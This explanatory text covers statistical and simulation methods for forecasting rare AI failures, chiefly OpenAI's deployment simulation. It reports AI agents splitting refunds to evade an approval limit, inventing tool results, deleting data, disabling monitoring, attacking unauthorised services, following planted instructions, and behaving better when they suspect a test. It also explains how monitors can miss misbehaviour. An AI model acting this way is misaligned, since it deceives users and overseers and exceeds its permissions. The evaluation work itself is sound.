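The shop can also test a larger share of risky cases than a random sample would contain, then correct its estimate for the difference. Suppose 1% of claims are for more than 100 euros, and these account for 18 of the 20 bad runs a month. A random test of 3,000 emails would contain about 30 large claims and would probably show no failures. If the shop instead tests 1,500 large claims and 1,500 ordinary ones, it should see about 13 or 14 failures.

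The raw failure rate in this test is about 0.45%, 45 times the true rate of 0.01%, because large claims make up half the test but only 1% of real emails. The shop corrects for this with *importance sampling*, weighting each result by that type of email's share in real use divided by its share in the test. The weight is 0.01/0.5 = 0.02 for a large claim and 0.99/0.5 = 1.98 for an ordinary one. The weighted failures add up to about 0.27 in 3,000 runs, or 0.009%, which is close to the true rate.

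The estimate is much less certain for ordinary claims. With no failures in 1,500 of them, the 3/n upper bound on their failure rate is 0.2%, which would allow almost 400 bad runs a month. A single failure among them would raise the estimated overall rate to about 0.075%, because each ordinary claim in the test has a large weight. The method works well only when the shop already knows roughly where the failures are.

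The same weighting works for live runs. The shop could read every run its monitor flags and a random 1% of the rest, counting each bad run in the random sample as 100. If the monitor flagged 18 bad runs a month and missed two, the shop would estimate 18 in most months. In about one month in fifty, it would find one of the two missed runs and estimate 118. The estimates would be right on average, but the shop would have to average many months of them to get a useful figure.

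Software can search for the risky cases. Kim and colleagues start with random versions of a maths problem, see which ones fail, and sample similar ones more often. This reduced the number of runs needed by a factor of 156 in the best case, but by less than 20 in others. It also revealed differences that an ordinary benchmark would miss. On one problem, two models both got more than 99.9% of answers right, but one failed 0.025% of the time and the other 0.061%. The method suits maths problems because a program can generate every version and check every answer, which it can't do for customers' emails.

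Angell and colleagues apply the idea to a model's answers. They alter the model's internal activity to make harmful answers more likely, then weight each answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. The method took 10 to 20 times fewer samples than testing the original model directly. It requires access to the model's weights and a judge that recognises harmful answers. They tried it only on single exchanges, not on agents.

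A tester without access to the weights could use the method from Eshra and colleagues, which estimates the probability of a rare failure in steps. If 10% of prompts produce a long answer, 10% of those a very long one, and 10% of those an extremely long one, the probability of an extremely long answer is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1%. The tester estimates each step separately, using new prompts similar to those that passed the previous step. The method found extremely long answers in ten models with published weights and in GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with as few as 200 prompts. Because it generates the prompts artificially, its probabilities are useful for comparing models under the same conditions but not for estimating how often users will see the failure.

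All these methods cause more failures than ordinary testing would. A failure such as an extremely long answer uses only extra computing time, but Schwarzer and Niekum warn that deliberately producing many severe failures may be dangerous even in a test.

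## Forecasts from tests checked against real use

Suppose the refund shop plans to give its agent a new model and wants to know how often the agent will make mistakes. It could take last month's real emails, have the new model answer them without sending anything to customers, and count the errors. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a method like this, called *deployment simulation*. After the release, the developer can measure how often each failure happens and compare that with the forecast.

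### How a deployment simulation works

Williams and colleagues, who developed the method at OpenAI, divide it into five steps:

1. The developer picks users' messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. It keeps each conversation up to the chosen message and deletes the rest.
2. The new model writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed before.
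4. The developer adds any new kinds to its list, fixes the instructions for a grading model, and has that model count each kind. The share of replies with a given misbehaviour is the forecast.
5. After the release, the same grading model, with the same instructions, counts the misbehaviour in real conversations with the new model.

For example, a user asks ChatGPT to add up some bills, gets an answer, and then asks for the total in dollars. In the simulation, the new model replies to the second request, with the old model's answer to the first still in the conversation. The user never sees the new reply and can't react to it, so the simulation covers one reply at a time. In preliminary experiments, simulating several exchanges did not meaningfully improve the forecasts.

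Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million conversations with GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 from August 2025 to March 2026. They automatically removed identifying details and used only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They left out business accounts, conversations with attached files, and all traffic from other companies' products, such as a refund agent built on an OpenAI model.

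For GPT-5.4 they forecast 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven were mostly forbidden content, such as hate or help with violent crime. Most of the other nine were forms of deception, such as inventing the result of a tool call. Using the same grader before and after the release makes the two counts comparable but can hide the grader's mistakes. If the grader misses half the lies both times, the forecast will look accurate even though both figures are too low.

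### Forecasts of direction and of rate

The simplest forecast is whether a failure will become more or less common. Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with OpenAI's existing test, made up of difficult prompts from real conversations in which earlier models had misbehaved. The comparison covered nine kinds of forbidden content at each of three launches, for 27 cases in total. In 13 of them, the rate in real use changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction of the change in 12 of those 13, and the difficult prompts did so in 7.

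The difficult prompts gave six wrong forecasts, three of them about extremism. No model had given an unsafe answer to any of the extremism prompts, so the test predicted no change each time. The simulation gave one wrong forecast, that sexual content would become rarer in GPT-5.2, but the real rate rose from 53 to 89 per 100,000 replies.

A developer can't restrict its forecasts to the rates that will change a lot, because nobody knows before a release which ones those will be. Across all 27 cases, forecasts based on the simulation were right in 20 and those based on the difficult prompts in 16, a much smaller lead than for the large changes alone. Only 4 of the 13 large changes came from GPT-5.4, the one launch for which the researchers fixed their forecasts before seeing the results. Forecasts based on the simulation were right for all four, and those based on the difficult prompts were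 right for two.

Forecasting the rate itself is harder. According to OpenAI, the median forecast across the launches was wrong by a factor of 1.5. But for GPT-5.4, the simulation did no better overall than assuming that each kind of misbehaviour would stay as common as it had been with GPT-5.2. It did better on 11 of the 20 kinds and worse on 9. The main statistical test, which scores a forecast by how probable it made the observed count, gave no evidence of an advantage (p = 0.66).

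One reason is that many rates hardly changed, so a forecast of "no change" was hard to beat. The simulation was closer than that forecast for 8 of the 11 rates that changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Its best forecast was of how often the model misstates or invents tool results. GPT-5.2 did this in 65 of every 100,000 replies. The simulation forecast 198 for GPT-5.4, and the real figure was 207. That warning would have been useful to a developer, but before the release the developer would still have had to decide whether the forecast increase was real or an error in the simulation.

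Williams and colleagues registered their forecasts in advance, improved the simulation after GPT-5.4 came out, and registered new forecasts before looking at the results. They later corrected two mistakes, both of which had favored the simulation in the comparisons. The simulation showed no significant advantage over the previous rate in any of the three versions of the analysis. The comparison with rates estimated from the difficult prompts was less stable, with p-values of 0.13, 0.006 and 0.047. Williams and colleagues do not treat the last value as confirmation, because they made the corrections after seeing the results.

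### The forecast for calculator hacking

The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for *calculator hacking*, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. The simulation forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2.

To measure such errors, Williams and colleagues use the *multiplicative error*, which is the larger of f/r and r/f, where f is the forecast and r is the real rate. A perfect forecast has an error of 1, and forecasts of half or double the real rate both have an error of 2. For calculator hacking, the error is 35.2/1.7, or about 21. To avoid dividing by zero when a failure never appears, they calculate each rate as (K + ½)/(N + 1), where K is the number of failures in N replies.

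GPT-5.2 had done this 11.0 times per 100,000 replies, so assuming no change would have been off by a factor of only 3.2. The simulation's forecast was well below GPT-5.2's rate, but the real rate more than tripled. A developer who trusted the forecast would have expected 17 cases per million replies, but there were 352.

The ratio doesn't show how many cases a forecast missed. For invented facts, the simulation forecast 127 cases per 100,000 replies and 322 occurred. The ratio is only 2.5, but the forecast was short by 195 cases, compared with about 34 for calculator hacking. Neither the ratio nor the shortfall reflects how much harm each case does, so a developer deciding whether to release a model also has to consider severity.

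Calculator hacking is also the best evidence that a simulation can reveal a new kind of failure. It first appeared in GPT-5.1, and Williams and colleagues' automated audit later found it in a simulated release of that model. They consider this limited evidence because it is one fairly common behaviour. They also already knew about it when they ran the audit. The audit of GPT-5.4's real conversations found no new kind of misbehaviour, so that launch provided no second test.

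### Errors from the replay and from changed conversations

A forecast can be wrong because the simulated environment differs from the real one. For example, a web search may return a different page than it did in real use. The forecast can also be wrong because people write different things to the new model than they did to the old one.

To measure these errors separately, Williams and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations after its release. The model and conversations were the same as in real use, so any difference in the rate must come from the surroundings. They then compared this replay with the original one, which had used GPT-5.2's conversations. Both replays had the same model and surroundings, so any difference between them came from the conversations.

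A forecast can be accurate partly by luck, because errors in opposite directions partly cancel. Suppose a failure occurs 40 times per 100,000 replies in real use. Replaying GPT-5.4's own conversations gives 20, and replaying GPT-5.2's gives 30. The test surroundings lower the estimate by a factor of 2, and using GPT-5.2's conversations raises it by a factor of 1.5. The forecast of 30 is therefore too low by a factor of only about 1.3.

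For GPT-5.4, most of the largest errors came from the surroundings, including most of the error on calculator hacking. With perfect surroundings, the largest error would have been about 2.5. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that the replays ran on different software from that used to serve ChatGPT users, a problem they have since addressed. This is encouraging because fixing software is easier than predicting what people will type.

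All four models were closely related and used in the same product, so changes in users' conversations could matter more for a bigger launch. If a new version of ChatGPT could make payments, the old conversations would contain few requests to pay anyone. Using the most recent conversations might help with gradual changes but not with a new ability like this.

OpenAI now corrects for some errors by replaying the same conversations with both the old model and the new one. If the replay misses half of each model's failures, both rates will be too low, but their ratio will still be right. The method works only if the replay distorts both models' behaviour about equally. In its system card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI used it to forecast that the model would produce about 40% more forbidden sexual content than GPT-5.5, with the rate rising from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies.

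The same document reports that using GPT-5.5 to replay its own conversations gave a median error of 1.2 for forbidden content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour. These figures measure the quality of the replay, not of the forecast for GPT-5.6. OpenAI could not fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had since changed the simulation too much. A company can keep old forecasts checkable by running its old measurements alongside the new ones, though this costs more.

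### Whether models recognise a replay as a test

Replaying real conversations also reduces evaluation awareness. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 complete records of its own runs and asked it whether each came from real use or from an evaluation. They also counted how often graders or oversight came up in its written reasoning during the runs.

| Source of the records | Classified as an evaluation | Reasoning about graders or oversight |
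|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT conversations | 5.4% | 0.12% |
| Simulated conversations | 5.1% | 0.08% |
| Traditional tests, in six groups | 98.9% to 100% | 0.84% to 76% |

GPT-5.2 identified the traditional tests mostly by obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request to save the answer in a file called `solution.py`. Most of the real conversations it misclassified as tests came from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

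The traditional tests in this comparison included coding benchmarks, a mathematics exam and artificial scenarios designed to tempt the model. They did not include OpenAI's difficult prompts, which also come from real conversations. Any test built from real conversations may therefore have this advantage, whether the developer samples them at random or picks the hardest. *Evaluation Awareness as a Threat to External Validity in AI Evaluations*, a survey, lists making tests resemble real use as one remedy.

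### Simulating an agent's tools

A chat model can often answer a replayed message from the text alone, but a coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls that depend on files, servers and other programs, most of which have changed since the original run. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could also cause the damage the simulation is meant to forecast. Williams and colleagues therefore had another model, GPT-5.4, simulate the tools' responses.

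They used about 120,000 runs by coding agents that OpenAI's employees had used. To make the invented responses more realistic, they gave the simulator four sources of information:

- the record of the original run, so that an identical tool call could get an identical response, including any temporary fault;
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in which the simulator could run commands;
- a searchable collection of tool calls and responses from other runs;
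- access to network services that let it read data but not change anything.

They tested the result by showing a judge, also based on GPT-5.4, the beginning of a run and two endings, one real and one simulated. The judge had to pick the real one. A judge that couldn't tell them apart would pick the simulated ending about half the time. This judge picked it in 11.6% of cases when the simulator had none of the four sources, and in 49.5% when it had all four.

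In later simulations judged by GPT-5.6 Sol, the figure was 42% for runs by GPT-5.6 Sol and 42.6% for runs by GPT-6 Astra. The simulations may have become less realistic, or the judge may have become better at spotting them.

### Why realistic runs don't guarantee accurate forecasts

A judge that guessed at random would also pick the simulated ending half the time. Williams and colleagues made such guessing less likely by improving the simulator's and the judge's instructions in turn over eight rounds. But the judge may still overlook a detail that would affect what an agent does.

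The 49.5% is also an average over runs that are mostly harmless. Suppose that in one run out of 2,000, a server returns a strange error and the agent responds by deleting someone's files. If the simulator replaces the strange error with an ordinary response, the run still looks realistic, but the forecast misses the deletion. Even if the simulator got every such run wrong, the judge's average would barely change. The record of the original run is also least useful when the new model does something the old one didn't, which may be how a new kind of harm begins.

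Comparing misbehaviour rates in simulated and real runs is more informative. When OpenAI replayed GPT-5.4's coding runs with GPT-5.4, the rates were similar, just about within the margins of error. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI forecast more severe misbehaviour than with GPT-5.5, such as deleting cloud data without asking or disabling a monitoring system. It then saw increases of similar size when employees used the model. This is the best evidence so far that the method works for agents, but it covers one launch inside one company, and OpenAI does not give the rates it saw in real use.

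The forecast also depends on which failures the monitor recognises. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 describes a test of the monitor on 21 real runs that staff had labelled as severe, with each run checked ten times. The monitor rated them as severe 97.6% of the time. OpenAI then removed the relevant category from the monitor's instructions to imitate a failure that nobody had described yet. The monitor still detected most of the severe cases, but it rated fewer than half of them as severe. At the time, human reviewers mainly read the runs that the monitor rated as severe, so they could easily have missed a new kind of failure.

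A model may also behave better in a simulation because it recognises the test, which was a concern with GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI replayed 54,218 of its employees' coding tasks with both Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol. The monitor flagged severe misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol, a difference too large to be chance. But Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of its runs, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original runs by various models. When OpenAI excluded the runs in which either model showed such awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer severe flags than Sol. Awareness is therefore a less likely explanation for the difference, though OpenAI could exclude only runs in which a model put its awareness into words.

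The monitor also relies on the models' written reasoning, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in it. Flags could therefore have fallen partly because the monitor misses more misbehaviour. This is more of a concern for misbehaviour such as deliberately doing poor research than for destructive actions such as deleting data, which a monitor can often identify from the action alone.

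UK AISI's security exercise gave the opposite ranking, with Astra more than four times as likely as Sol to complete a simulated supply-chain attack. Both results may be right, because OpenAI's employees mostly gave their agents ordinary coding tasks, and a random sample of those would contain few situations like AISI's.

### What outsiders can check with public conversations

Outsiders can't repeat OpenAI's forecasts because they don't have its users' conversations. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tested whether WildChat could be a substitute. WildChat contains a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users got free access to ChatGPT's models in exchange for letting researchers publish what they wrote.

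Sheahan and Carroll, who also worked on the main study, had OpenAI's newer models rewrite the final replies in about 100,000 of these conversations. For GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the resulting forecasts had an average multiplicative error of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private conversations. The WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less in a given way 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The new replies also reproduced GPT-5.1's calculator hacking at a rate similar to the rate in real use, although the conversations were written before that model existed.

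Outsiders usually can't see a model's full reasoning either. Without that reasoning, the average error for misaligned behaviour rose from 2.5 to 3.1 in the main study. This increase was not statistically significant, but Sheahan and Carroll found that accuracy fell much more for one behaviour, presenting uncertain information as certain. That makes sense, because a confident answer may look the same whether or not the model had doubts.

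WildChat is a poor basis for forecasting how agents behave, because about two-thirds of the sampled conversations contain at most two user messages and 3% are only a greeting. Sheahan and Carroll report errors about 37 times as large for the six kinds of misbehaviour most closely connected to agents' work. The exact figure is doubtful because it is hard to reconcile with the much smaller average errors in the same post, but forecasts for agents were clearly worse.

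An outside researcher can therefore use WildChat to compare models on common failures in chat, or to question a company's claim that its new model lies less than its old one. Sheahan and Carroll compared 15 models from four companies this way, using GPT-5.4 to judge the replies. Anthropic researchers had also assessed 11 of these models with Petri, a tool that generates artificial test conversations, and the two methods ranked 53 of the 55 pairs in the same order.

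The WildChat results may reflect a general tendency to behave safely that also matters in Petri's more serious scenarios. Sheahan and Carroll also suggest, more cautiously, that Petri's overall scores may largely reflect common failures, such as following instructions badly. The judge may also have favoured OpenAI's models. Repeating the comparison with o3 as the judge hardly changed the ranking, but o3 is also an OpenAI model.

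All of the checks against ChatGPT's real traffic come from OpenAI, so outsiders have to rely on OpenAI's figures for the real rates. Another developer could show whether the method works outside OpenAI by trying it on its own users' conversations and publishing the forecast errors.

### Turning an observed failure into a test

Even with a realistic environment and an accurate grader, a simulation can reveal only failures that occur in its sample. OpenAI says it can't expect to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages, and that red-team tests remain necessary for these rarer failures.

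After seeing a rare failure once, a developer can recreate the situation and run it as often as needed. The shop could do this with the 240-euro refund that its agent split into three payments. It would save the customer's email, the order, the agent's instructions and the payment service's limit, then use them in a copy of the shop where no money moves. The test should fail any agent that pays more than 100 euros on one order without approval, however it divides the payments. The shop should also include valid claims for smaller amounts, so that an agent can't pass by refusing everyone.

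Before relying on the test, the shop should run the old agent on it several times. If the old agent no longer splits the refund, the test may be missing something that caused the failure, such as an earlier message. A single replay without the failure doesn't show that the problem is fixed. When OpenAI replayed the failures of its long-running model with new safeguards, it noted that the model might not try the same unwanted action again, because its behaviour is partly random and the replay copied the original surroundings imperfectly.

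OpenAI also based a test on the breach of Hugging Face. The test used the hardest tasks in ExploitGym, with a second copy of each answer hidden in a nearby service that the agent had no permission to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol made a substantial attack on the hidden copy in 55.4% of runs, so the test can detect unauthorised attacks. Astra never attacked it, and solved the assigned task in 1.3% of runs. OpenAI says it did not design training tasks to match this test, though it did penalise cheating and unauthorised actions in other tasks.

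Astra's result is encouraging, but its reasoning often considered whether the task was deliberately impossible, so it may have behaved better because it suspected a test. OpenAI also points out that the test covers only two planted services in unusually difficult security tasks, so even a perfect result is weak evidence about other work. If a developer trains later models on the same situations, a pass will be even weaker evidence.

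The shop's test has similar gaps. It would catch a refund split across three payments, but it would miss one split across two orders or a customer who persuades the agent to send a gift card instead. The shop can add these cases once someone thinks of them or a customer tries them.

OpenAI is still adding cases of its own. Because the agents that attacked Hugging Face had organised themselves through messages, it built another test in which an agent with a browsing task can find a message board containing improper instructions. Sol used the board in 84% of runs and followed the instructions in 52%. Astra used it in 27% and never followed them. OpenAI had also noticed agents communicating with each other while working for the same user in the same harness, but none of its published measurements covers that.
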